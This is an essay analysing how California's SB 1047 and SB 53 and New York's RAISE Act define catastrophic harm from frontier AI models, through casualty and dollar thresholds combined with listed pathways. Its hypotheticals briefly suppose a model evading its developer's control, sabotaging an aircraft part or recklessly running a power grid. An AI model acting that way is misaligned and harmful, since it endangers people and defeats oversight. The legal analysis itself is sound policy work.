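# The harm pathways that decide which deaths and losses count as catastrophic in AI statutes

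## How an AI statute combines a figure with a cause

Since 2024, legislators in several American states have written bills about the worst harm that the largest AI models might do. These bills have to define catastrophe because they require developers to manage catastrophic risks and leave ordinary product faults to other law. The definitions that began in California have two parts. The first is a threshold figure, either a number of casualties or a sum in dollars, that the harm must reach. The second is a list of pathways, or ways of causing harm, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Deaths or losses count only if they arise through one of these pathways.

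### Two California bills

The pattern starts with SB 1047, a bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered developers of any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. It could not have released the model if doing so carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophe. It would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026 and had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation led to death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat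 violation. Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the amount of harm in the definition.

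Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, and Longterm Wiki says it took effect on January 1, 2026. The act, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The act also protects employees who report dangers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the act a "very light-touch approach", because developers need only explain whether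 and how they deal with catastrophic risks, and the act sets no standard for doing so. A violation, such as a missing document, a misleading statement or an unreported incident, carries a penalty of at most $1 million. SB 53 sets no penalty for the harm itself, so the definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what developers have to think and write about.

### The objection

In its simplest form, the low-threshold objection is that 50 casualties, $500 million or $1 billion is too low a threshold for catastrophe, because ordinary accidents and losses reach that scale. Fifty-one people would not fill an ordinary airliner, and a bad storm can do a billion dollars of damage.

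Critics often make a more general complaint as well, that the definitions are too broad. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition's letter against SB 1047, objected that "critical harms" covered automated phishing campaigns as well as weapons of mass destruction. *SB 53*, a summary from the Wharton School, reports that industry representatives also found the later definition too broad.

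Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, by contrast, calls the same figures too high, because an employee who wants the act's protection for a warning about catastrophic risk has to connect the warning to harm on that scale. An employee who reports a breach of the act's disclosure rules does not have to make that connection. The article also asks whether the standard would cover human error or a design vulnerability. That depends on the rest of the definition, not on the figure.

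### The conditions in SB 53

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a certain kind of harm. Five conditions pick out the harm.

1. **Size.** Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury (call the number N), or damage to or loss of property comes to more than $1 billion (call the sum D). Deaths and serious injuries go into one total, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.
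2. **A single incident (S).** Sixty crashes in a year with one death each do not add up to sixty.
3. **A pathway.** In the incident the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (W); engage, with no meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it (A); or evade the control of its developer or user (E).
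4. **Material contribution (M).** The developer's work on the model, or its use or release of the model, must contribute materially to the harm.
5. **No exclusion (X).** The act removes risks from information that the public could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of the model with other software where the model made no material contribution.

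Put together, the harm H looks like this:

> H = (N > 50 or D > $1 billion) and S and (W or A or E) and M and not X

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm that reaches either the casualty figure or the dollar figure and comes about through at least one of the listed pathways. The definition therefore excludes harm of any size that comes about in an unlisted way. It also excludes listed conduct that could not foreseeably cause that much harm.

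The statute's grammar is ambiguous. The phrase "arising from a single incident" comes directly after the words about property, and courts sometimes apply a trailing phrase only to the words nearest to it. On that reading, the pathways would limit only the billion-dollar property threshold, and the casualties would not need to arise from any of them. But the list includes murder, assault and nuclear weapons, which are ways of killing and injuring people, so it would be odd if it applied only to property.

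### An aircraft and 60 deaths

In a hypothetical case, an aircraft manufacturer asks a frontier model to help design a part for the tail. The model gets a load calculation wrong, the engineers who check its work miss the error, and the aircraft crashes, killing all 60 people on board.

N is 60, which meets the figure, and the deaths came from a single incident. The model contributed materially, because the part would have held without its error, and none of the exclusions applies. W is false because nobody built or released a weapon. A is false for two reasons. Engineers were supervising the work, and even without supervision, a mistake in arithmetic is not a cyberattack and would not be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human designer had made it. E is false because the model was doing what its user asked, although it made a mistake. Since all three pathways are false, the whole formula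 is false, and it would still be false if the wreck had also destroyed $2 billion of property.

So a developer could leave this sort of accident out of the catastrophic risks in its SB 53 framework. It also would not have to report the crash as a critical safety incident, because a crash of this kind involves no stolen model, loss of control or deception of the developer. SB 53's duties add to those under existing law, so the rules on aviation safety and defective products still apply.

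The harm would count if the model had instead been working with no supervision and had altered the part in order to bring the aircraft down. The same 60 people would have died, but a human who did this would have committed murder, so A would be true. If the only foreseeable result of such sabotage were the loss of a small plane with 20 seats, the harm would again not count, because the deaths would fall short of the figure.

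### Summaries that lose the "and"

Many people will learn about SB 53 from a summary, and several careful organisations have got this part of it wrong. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, presents catastrophic risk as a list of four items joined by "or": 50 or more people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damages; expert-level help with a weapon; criminal conduct or a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention; or evasion of control. Wharton's summary has the same four items, also joined by "or". Both versions list the figure alongside the pathways, so that any one item is enough by itself.

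Another common mistake is to leave out the pathways altogether. Johnson's CalMatters article, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, described a model with the ability to kill or injure at least 50 people or to do over $1 billion of damage, but didn't mention the pathways. A Stateline report at News From The States did much the same. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out the full definition correctly in the body of its analysis, but the synopsis on the first page describes catastrophic risks only as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". All of these writers were probably just saving space.

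The two errors distort the law in different ways, as three possible harms show. Each row gives the worst outcome that anyone could foresee.

| Worst foreseeable outcome | SB 53 as enacted | As the Future of Privacy Forum and Wharton list it | As Johnson gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A design error brings down an aircraft and kills 60 | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| A model slips out of its user's control and deletes one firm's test files | Outside | Inside | Outside |
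| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 | Inside | Inside | Inside |

If "or" replaces "and" between the figure and the list of harm pathways, the statute seems to cover every accident of the right size, whatever its cause, and every act on the list, however trivial its result. This makes the objection that the threshold is too low look stronger than it is, and a critic could fairly say that half of the definition has no threshold at all. If the pathways are left out, the statute seems to expand only to cover more large accidents. The objection is about exactly those accidents, and a reader who has seen only the figure cannot know that the statute answers it by also requiring a listed pathway.

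A subtler version of this error appears in a law firm's client alert, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It gives the figure and then adds that this "includes scenarios such as" weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control. "Such as" turns a closed list into a set of examples, so the aircraft could count as another. The short summary in AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gets all this right by giving the figure, then the words about a single incident, then a colon and the list.

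Mistakes of this sort can affect legislation. During the debate over the earlier bill, SB 1047, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that possible misreadings of the text had already influenced the final amendment.

### Two corrections, and a test

SB 1047, the 2024 bill, did not set a number of deaths, though people often assume that both bills did. It referred to "mass casualties" without defining the phrase, and its only numerical threshold was $500 million in damage. The figure of 50 people came from later drafting, so arguments about whether 50 is too few don't apply to SB 1047. Summaries of the bill also left out the harm pathways. Fortune (2024) described the harm as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million, and *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, gave nearly the same description.

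SB 1047's cyber pathway counted only attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power and water whose failure would do serious damage to the state. Under SB 53, a cyberattack on any target counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and the harm is large enough. SB 53 is broader on this point, although the committee called it much narrower than SB 1047 overall.

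The low-threshold objection rests on ordinary events such as crashes, storms, outages and business losses. **A pathway answers the objection to the extent that it excludes those events.** This can be tested by checking which events that reach the figure would still qualify through a listed pathway. SB 53 easily excludes the aircraft crash. It does less well on a billion-dollar fraud by an unsupervised model, because its list includes theft by false pretense and large frauds are a familiar kind of loss. The answer may therefore differ between pathways and between statutes, since each legislature has worded its list a little differently.

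Some critics may think that 51 casualties are too few to call a catastrophe, even if a chemical weapon caused them. Listing causes does not resolve their objection, which is to the figure itself.

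## The four kinds of critical harm in SB 1047, and the 2024 objection to its $500 million figure

The drafts of SB 1047 kept the $500 million figure from March to August 2024 but repeatedly changed the harm pathways that accompanied it. Some of those changes made it easier for an ordinary accident to count as a critical harm.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The central term in the draft of March 20 was "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in April, a model had such a capability if someone could use it to bring about any of four harms:

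- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that caused mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously did something that would be criminal if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Each of the four kinds of harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, the bill's term for a model large enough to fall under it.

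This condition would have excluded many ordinary disasters, because they also happen without AI. Aircraft makers could miscalculate loads long before they had language models, so a model that made such an error on a tail part would hardly have made a crash significantly easier to cause.

The term also determined each developer's obligations. A developer who could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety, could make a "positive safety determination" and skip many of the bill's safeguards. The developer had to make this determination before training the model and certify it under penalty of perjury.

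By June the mechanism had become the "limited duty exemption", and the California Chamber of Commerce had found the obvious flaw that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, proposed to abolish the exemption and make every developer of a covered model assess the model's risks. It also proposed to replace "hazardous capability" with "critical harm", because the bill switched between the two terms.

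The same amendments dropped the condition that a harm be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. In the committee's example, a robot goes on a stabbing spree, and the bill might not have covered the harm because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the amendments kept an exclusion for publicly accessible information.

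The robot is a fair example, but an exception for autonomous violence would have covered it. The repair went further and removed the definition's most general test for harms of a kind that happen anyway, so the definition had to rely more on the pathways to identify those harms.

The item on autonomous crime changed the most:

| Version (2024) | Conduct by an autonomous or lightly supervised model that counts | Harm it must cause |
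|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Anything that would be criminal if a human did it | $500 million of damage |
| June 5 | Any violation of the Penal Code, given the necessary mental state, that injures someone or steals or harms property | $500 million of damage |
| Proposed June 18 | A serious or violent felony, given the requisite mental state | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| Final, August | A Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |

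Before June, deaths counted as a critical harm only if they came from a CBRN weapon or fell under the open-ended last item. If an autonomous model killed hundreds of people but did less than $500 million of damage, the crime item did not cover it. The June amendments allowed mass casualties to qualify under both the crime and cyberattack items.

The June wording on felonies would also have excluded most accidents, because California mainly classifies offences like murder, robbery and arson as "serious" or "violent" felonies. The August text replaced it with a test based on the state of mind a crime requires, and some accidents can meet that test.

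### The final list

The enrolled bill, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, lists four kinds of critical harm. In each case, a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

The item on weapons covers the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties", with no dollar figure. A radiological device that made a city centre unusable and cost billions, but hurt hardly anyone, would have had to qualify as another kind of critical harm. The objection that the threshold is too low is weakest for this item, because a nerve agent is not an ordinary cause of mass casualties, whatever number counts as "mass".

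The cyber item covers mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model could either carry out the attack itself or give a person "precise instructions" for it, so general help with programming would not have been enough. Losses from a series of attacks count together. The California Legislature defined critical infrastructure as physical or virtual "assets, systems, and networks" whose loss would severely damage California's physical or economic security, or people's health or safety. Including "economic security" makes the definition fairly wide, so it might well cover a payments network or a large port, though almost certainly not a shop's customer database.

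The crime item covers mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct, on two conditions:

1. The model acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
2. The conduct results in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and it would be a Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. Soliciting or aiding such a crime is enough.

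The second condition is an as-if-human test: it asks whether a person who did what the model did would have committed a crime.

The crime item covers some attacks that the cyber item leaves out. Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime under California's Penal Code, so a model that did so largely unsupervised could have fallen under the crime item whatever the target. The cyber item's restriction to critical infrastructure would have mattered mostly where a person carried out the attack and the model only supplied instructions.

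The crime item is looser than SB 53 in two other ways. "Limited" oversight is easier to show than the absence of meaningful oversight, since an engineer who glances at a summary once a day provides some supervision but not much. The item also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so separate fatal crashes over a year could count together if each involved the conduct the item covers.

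The last item takes in "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the rest. This is the catch-all clause.

The bill does not define "damage", so it's unclear whether sales lost during an outage would have counted. The dollar amounts would have risen every year from 2026 with California's consumer price index, so inflation alone would not have made the $500 million figure easier to reach.

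### Three exclusions

The bill excluded three kinds of harm, even where the figure and an item were both met. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model. The second was harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to do the harm. The third was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

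The June amendments introduced the information exclusion, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged two problems with its version. AI developers would in effect get some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what other people post on them, and the information someone found online might have come from another advanced AI. The August text addressed the second problem by requiring a source other than a covered model.

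The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, describes the risks that remain after this exclusion as "marginal risks". Bioweapon instructions that anyone can find with a search engine are excluded. The guide also says judges would often apply the exclusion about the developer's role by asking whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm, or whether a malicious person could have caused it anyway.

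This but-for test differs from the similar-sounding "significantly more difficult" condition in the March version. The test applies to one particular harm, while the March condition was about how hard it is to cause harm of that sort. The robot passes the but-for test because its victims would not have been stabbed without it, even though knives are easy to get. The aircraft also passes, because the tail would have held if the model had got the load right. The exclusions are good at removing harms to which the model added nothing, but they don't remove an ordinary kind of accident that a model happened to cause.

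### Accidents that are also crimes

Most familiar crimes, such as murder and theft, require intent. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Gross negligence is extreme carelessness, far beyond an ordinary mistake, and a person can be grossly negligent without wanting harm or even noticing the danger. California's manslaughter law covers some deaths caused by gross negligence, on the roads and elsewhere.

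Suppose an electricity company lets a covered model run part of its grid, with one technician checking on it occasionally. During a windstorm, the model keeps a badly worn line live despite repeated sensor warnings. The line falls and starts a fire that kills 80 people.

A human operator who ignored the same warnings might well be charged with manslaughter, even though most people would call the fire an accident. The model had limited supervision, and 80 deaths are very probably "mass casualties", so the fire would probably be a critical harm under SB 1047. Events like this lead critics to say these thresholds are too low.

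The aircraft that killed 60 people is a harder case. Engineers checked the model's work, so human oversight was not obviously limited, and one wrong calculation is ordinary carelessness. If the company had removed the engineers and the model had skipped the load tests, the crash could have counted. It still would not count under SB 53, whose list of crimes includes murder but not manslaughter.

(It is odd to call a model careless at all, and the as-if-human test leaves open whose state of mind matters. The June draft had imagined a human "with the requisite mental state". The August text left those words out.)

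This gap is limited because gross negligence is hard to prove and the crime item applies only when a lightly supervised model is in charge. The item excludes storms, honest mistakes and bad luck. But accidents that kill dozens of people often involve somebody who ignored every warning, so the item is probably least effective at filtering out disasters large enough to reach the threshold.

There is still an argument for including these cases. If a developer sells a model that can run a power grid with almost nobody watching, it seems reasonable to expect the developer to consider whether the model might run it very badly. But anyone who defends covering certain accidents this way concedes that the list doesn't exclude them all.

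### How far the catch-all might reach

The catch-all could have removed the filter entirely. On its broadest reading, it covers any grave harm to public safety and security as severe as the listed ones, whatever the cause. An aircraft design error that killed 60 people would then count even if many engineers had checked the work, and the other items would be little more than examples.

When a list of specific things ends in general words, courts usually take the general words to cover only things of the same kind, a rule called *ejusdem generis*. The listed harms come from a weapon, an attack or a crime, so under this rule the catch-all would cover other harms that involve comparable wrongdoing, but not the aircraft case. A truck bomb that someone built from a model's instructions would be a good candidate. It falls outside the listed harms because it is neither a CBRN weapon nor a cyberattack,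 and the model did not act by itself.

Two features of the bill support the narrower reading. First, if severity alone were enough, the conditions about critical infrastructure, limited oversight and states of mind would seem to serve little purpose, since a harm that failed one of them could usually qualify under the catch-all. Second, the bill's findings also use the phrase "public safety and security", in describing "novel threats" such as weapons of mass destruction and weapons with "cyber-offensive capabilities". A structural failure in an aircraft is not a novel threat in that sense.

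The clause's wording supports the opposite reading, because it compares unlisted harms with the listed ones only by "severity", not by kind. A judge could fairly conclude that the drafters had chosen severity as their test of similarity and that the court should not add a second test.

The narrower reading seems better, mostly because the wide one makes much of the definition pointless. But a developer would have had to write a safety protocol long before a court ruled on the question, and a cautious lawyer would have planned for the wide reading. Either reading excludes purely commercial losses. If a trading firm lost $500 million through a model's bad bets, that would not be a harm to public safety. This exclusion limits the objection that the dollar threshold is too low, even though the clause is so loose about casualties.

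### The fine that a single death could trigger

Many people thought SB 1047 made developers liable once their model had caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A startup founder who supported the bill wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the attorney general could sue when AI had caused that much harm. Another supporter, the computer scientist Aaronson, wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that a company could be sued if it failed to take reasonable precautions and its AI then caused catastrophic harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and one of the bill's most forceful opponents, gave much the same account to the podcast host Sriram in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*.

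In the enrolled text, however, the figure is part of the definition of critical harm, which determines the harms developers must guard against. The bill required a developer to test for the risk of critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and keep the model off the market if the risk was unreasonable. These duties applied before any harm occurred. A developer could also have to report a safety incident that had not caused critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if it demonstrably increased the risk of such harm.

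The penalties are in a separate section, which does not mention $500 million. For a fine based on the cost of training, the attorney general would have had to show two things:

1. The developer violated one of the bill's requirements.
2. The violation caused a death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or else posed an imminent threat to public safety.

One death is enough, and so in principle is a modest amount of property damage. For a model that took $100 million of computing power, the limits of 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one would be $10 million and $30 million. (In the March draft the percentages applied to the whole cost of development except labour.)

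Suppose a self-driving car, an example from the 2024 debate, runs on a covered model and kills one pedestrian. One death is far short of a critical harm, and would not by itself have exposed the developer to a fine under SB 1047. If the developer had also skipped its tests for help with bioweapons, in violation of the bill, there would still be no ground for a fine of this kind, because that violation did not cause the death. But if the developer had failed to build the required shutdown, and a working one would have stopped the car in time, the violation arguably did cause the death, and the developer could owe millions of dollars.

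The hard cases lie between these two. A developer's safety protocol might be generally worse than its rivals', and the bill made that comparison relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Courts would have had to decide whether a generally poor protocol had "caused" a particular crash. They might have required a close link, since the duty was to take care against catastrophes, not ordinary crashes.

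Some descriptions came closer to the bill's text. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, noted that the attorney general could act over an imminent threat to public safety as well as severe harm. It also described the harms by their pathways: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes a model commits autonomously. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* correctly tied most fines to violations that cause harm or pose an imminent risk, with no minimum amount of harm.

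The confusion also affects the objection that the threshold was too low. Under the bill, a loss alone would not have led to a fine, however large it was. Someone who takes $500 million for a trigger of liability could miss this and complain that one ordinary industrial loss might ruin a company. But critics who worried about fines for small accidents had a point that the figure does not answer, because once a developer had broken the rules, there was no minimum loss for a fine.

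### What the critics objected to

Andreessen Horowitz, which led much of the opposition, based its published case against the bill on objections other than the $500 million figure. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, complained that the definitions of hazardous capabilities were "way too vague, ambiguous, and subject to interpretation". He also said that developers would have to prove a negative, and compared the bill to "holding car manufacturers liable for every accident" involving a driver who had modified the car. He opposed any liability for models and wanted laws aimed at malicious users instead.

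His interview came out on June 19, the day after the committee hearing on replacing "hazardous capability" and abolishing the exemption that depended on it, so some of his complaints were about text that was about to be removed. His complaint about vagueness still applies to the final bill, which gives no number for "mass casualties" and sets no clear limit on the catch-all.

The supporters had answers to the other objections. The final bill required reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law that is much less demanding than proof that a model can never do harm. Brookings said the most significant misrepresentations of the bill included claims about how confident a developer had to be in its model's safety, about perjury, and about the scope of the "kill switch". It accepted that the earlier text of May 16 had a real problem with modified models, because another developer could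 keep altering a model indefinitely without taking over the liability for it. The comparison with car makers therefore had some merit. Under the August text, anyone who did enough further training, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, although the original developer remained responsible for copies with smaller changes.

As for targeting malicious users, the founder who wrote in the Los Angeles Times pointed out that cyberattacks and the use of bioweapons are already illegal. SB 1047 was meant to prevent such harm.

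In the interview with Sriram, recorded about a week before the Assembly voted, Casado said that nobody had yet shown the "marginal risk" of AI models, meaning the danger they add to that of existing software on a network. He thought that a model's size gave no indication of how dangerous it was, and that a small model trained on sensitive data could be worse than a huge general one. He also said that unclear liability would stop companies like Meta from releasing models openly. If there had to be new rules, he would have started with particular applications, such as deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. He did not mention the $500 million figure.

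The final definition already contained a version of his marginal-risk test, because it excluded information that people can get elsewhere. The bill was therefore not aimed at harms to which a model adds nothing. The exclusion doesn't fully answer his objection, though, because he doubted that there was any marginal risk worth legislating about yet, and an exclusion cannot settle that.

Online commenters objected to the figure itself more plainly. Some questioned whether a $500 million cyberattack was really so terrible, and named three incidents that had supposedly cost more: NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, and the data breaches at the marketing company Epsilon and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Others suspected that the coding assistants of 2024 could already help write a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that would do damage on a similar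 scale. At least one reader sympathetic to the bill also thought its bar for massive harm was somewhat too low, though not a terrible choice.

The three incidents are weaker examples than they look, regardless of their cost. The cyber item applies only to critical infrastructure, which does not include a marketing company's list of email addresses. The crime item could cover a data theft from any company, but only if a model had carried it out with little supervision. NotPetya comes closest because it disrupted shipping and other essential services. A similar attack could have qualified if a covered model had conducted it or provided precise instructions. The pathways therefore exclude some familiar hacks but still include a large attack on infrastructure, which people have also carried out without AI.

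One supporter replied by conceding that $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure is not so bad in the grand scheme of things. But he argued that an AI system able to cause it would be bad, since whoever controls the system could ask for another attack the next day. On this view, the figure measures what a model can do, and the size of the first loss matters much less than someone's ability to repeat it.

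This is a good answer for cyberattacks and weapons, but it is less convincing where the size of the loss depends mostly on the victim. A mediocre attack can do enormous damage if thousands of companies have failed to update their software, and a second attempt may do much less once they have updated it. The reply is also weak for accidents that qualify through gross negligence, such as a grid fire, because nobody would be trying to repeat them. A flaw in a widely used model might cause a second fire in another company's grid, but that risk depends on how many copies of the model are running, not on what an attacker could make it do.

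The condition that the committee removed in June matters to the botnet example. The March draft would have excluded an attack that a coding assistant made only a little easier than hackers' existing tools already did. The August text applies a looser test, which is whether the assistant "materially enabled" the harm by giving precise instructions that an ordinary person could not reasonably have found elsewhere.

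### The veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 32 to 1, and Fortune reported a 41 to 9 vote in the Assembly in August. Newsom then vetoed it. His objection to singling out models by size and cost is close to Casado's. Neither that objection nor his point about high-risk settings concerns the $500 million figure, the undefined term "mass casualties" or the list of pathways.

Casado later told Fortune (2024) that a venture capitalist should not be driving the conversation about regulation, but that in this case he had been. His part of it was mostly about which models the law should cover and who should be liable for them. No court has had to decide which harms the catch-all covered, because the bill never took effect.

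## How the list was redrafted in New York and California in 2025

In 2025, legislators left out the catch-all clause and specified a number of casualties, which SB 1047 had never done. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June. Its sponsor, State Senator Gounardes, described it in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) as requiring large AI developers to plan against "widespread harm and destruction". In California, Wiener rewrote SB 53's definition twice between early July and early September.

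### New York's two pathways

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept SB 1047's term, "critical harm". It meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property". A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, through one of two pathways:

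- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon;
- conduct by a model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it, provided the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

The second item closely follows SB 1047's final text, and soliciting or aiding such a crime still counts. But it requires more autonomy, since SB 1047 required only that human oversight be "limited".

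New York's list had no separate item for cyberattacks, but an attack that a model carried out by itself would usually have qualified because computer tampering is a crime in the state. An attack that a person carried out with a model's advice would not have qualified, however many people died. SB 1047 would have counted that attack if it hit critical infrastructure and the model had given precise instructions.

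The list still covered some accidents, because recklessness was enough. The grid fire imagined earlier killed 80 people, too few for this definition. If it had killed 120 while nobody was supervising the model, it could well have counted as a critical harm, since a reckless killing is manslaughter in New York.

When a person inflicts the harm, the act attributes it to the developer only if three more conditions are met. The developer's activities must be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct must be reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities. Finally, a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions matter most for weapons, because they apply when a terrorist uses a model's help to inflict the harm. The second condition could be hard to meet. A nerve agent attack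 is a foreseeable result of releasing a carelessly built model, but few people would call it a probable one. Courts don't always read "probable" to mean more likely than not, though, so the condition may have been easier to meet than it looks.

The definition also had greater legal effect than SB 53's. A developer could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. New York replaced this definition in 2026.

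### The three texts

The table sets the New York definition beside SB 53 as it stood on July 8 and on September 5.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, July 8 | SB 53, September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Dollars | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Kind of loss | Damages to rights in money or property | Damage to rights in money or property | Damage to, or loss of, property, but not a fall in the value of equity |
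| Incident or series | No rule | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon | As in July |
| Cyberattacks | No separate item | Conducting or assisting an attack | Conducting an attack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Autonomous crime | Any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with no meaningful human intervention | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
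| Evading control | No item | Evading the developer's or user's control | As in July |
| Exclusions | None, apart from the three conditions on harm by another person | None | Publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, and combinations with other software where the model made no material contribution |

In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "similarly define" the risks at issue. Their numerical thresholds differed by only one casualty, but their harm pathways were much less similar. At the time, a cyberattack by a person with a model's help counted in California but not in New York, while a reckless killing by an unsupervised model counted more clearly in New York.

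### Two rounds of changes in California

Wiener first agreed to amendments, for the committee's hearing on July 16, that lowered the casualty figure from more than 100 to more than 50. The same amendments replaced "rights in money or property" with damage to, or loss of, property, and added murder and assault to the crimes. They did not change the wording about a "scheme, or course of conduct," and assisting a cyberattack still counted.

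Most of the narrowing came seven weeks later, in the September 5 text. So for part of the summer SB 53 combined the lower figure with most of the wider pathways, and on most points that version was broader than the ones before and after it. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of a second hearing on September 11, the chair explains that the bill had come back because amendments on the Assembly floor had substantially changed it.

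Nobody seems to have explained why the casualty figure fell from 100 to 50. The committee's July analysis discusses audits, reporting deadlines and a new revenue threshold at some length, but the new casualty figure appears only in the marked-up text of the bill. It comes below a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", a label that doesn't seem to fit halving the figure. Neither Wiener nor his witnesses mentioned the change in September. The committee did say that the July amendments as a whole would "tighten and strengthen" the bill. A lower figure fits that aim, but this is only a guess at the reason.

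The same July analysis had praised the earlier figures of more than 100 casualties or $1 billion as a "high threshold" that would capture "only the most dire situations". The committee's September analysis repeats most of that passage, with 50 in place of 100, but omits that remark.

The committee was much more open about the later changes. Its September analysis lists a dozen ways the bill had been narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns". Some, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, did not affect the definition of catastrophic risk. The narrower definitions and new exemptions changed what counted as a catastrophic risk in several ways.

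The redrafting probably narrowed the cyberattack category the most. Under the July version, a model only had to "assist" in an attack, so writing malware for a human hacker could have qualified. Under the September version, the model had to carry out the attack itself, with no meaningful human oversight.

The September list dropped "a serious or violent felony" from the item on crime, a phrase that SB 1047's drafters had also tried in June 2024 and abandoned by August. Murder and assault, which remain, cover most of the ways such a felony could kill or injure dozens of people, and the crimes that dropped out are mainly crimes against property. If an unsupervised model set fire to $2 billion of empty warehouses without hurting anyone, the July list would have covered the fire, because arson is a serious felony in California. The September list omits arson, so the fire would count only if the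 model had also evaded someone's control or used a cyberattack to start it. The September text also requires more autonomy, replacing "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The single-incident rule stopped separate losses from being added together over time. Under the July draft, many small losses from a year-long scheme could together reach $1 billion.

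The change in the kind of loss matters for the objection that $1 billion is an ordinary sum. A share is a form of property, so someone could have argued that a fall in its price was damage to the owner's rights. For a company worth $500 billion, a fall of 0.2 percent wipes out $1 billion, and that can happen in an afternoon of ordinary trading. A fairly minor attack on a very large company might therefore have reached the July figure through the company's share price alone. The September text rules this out.

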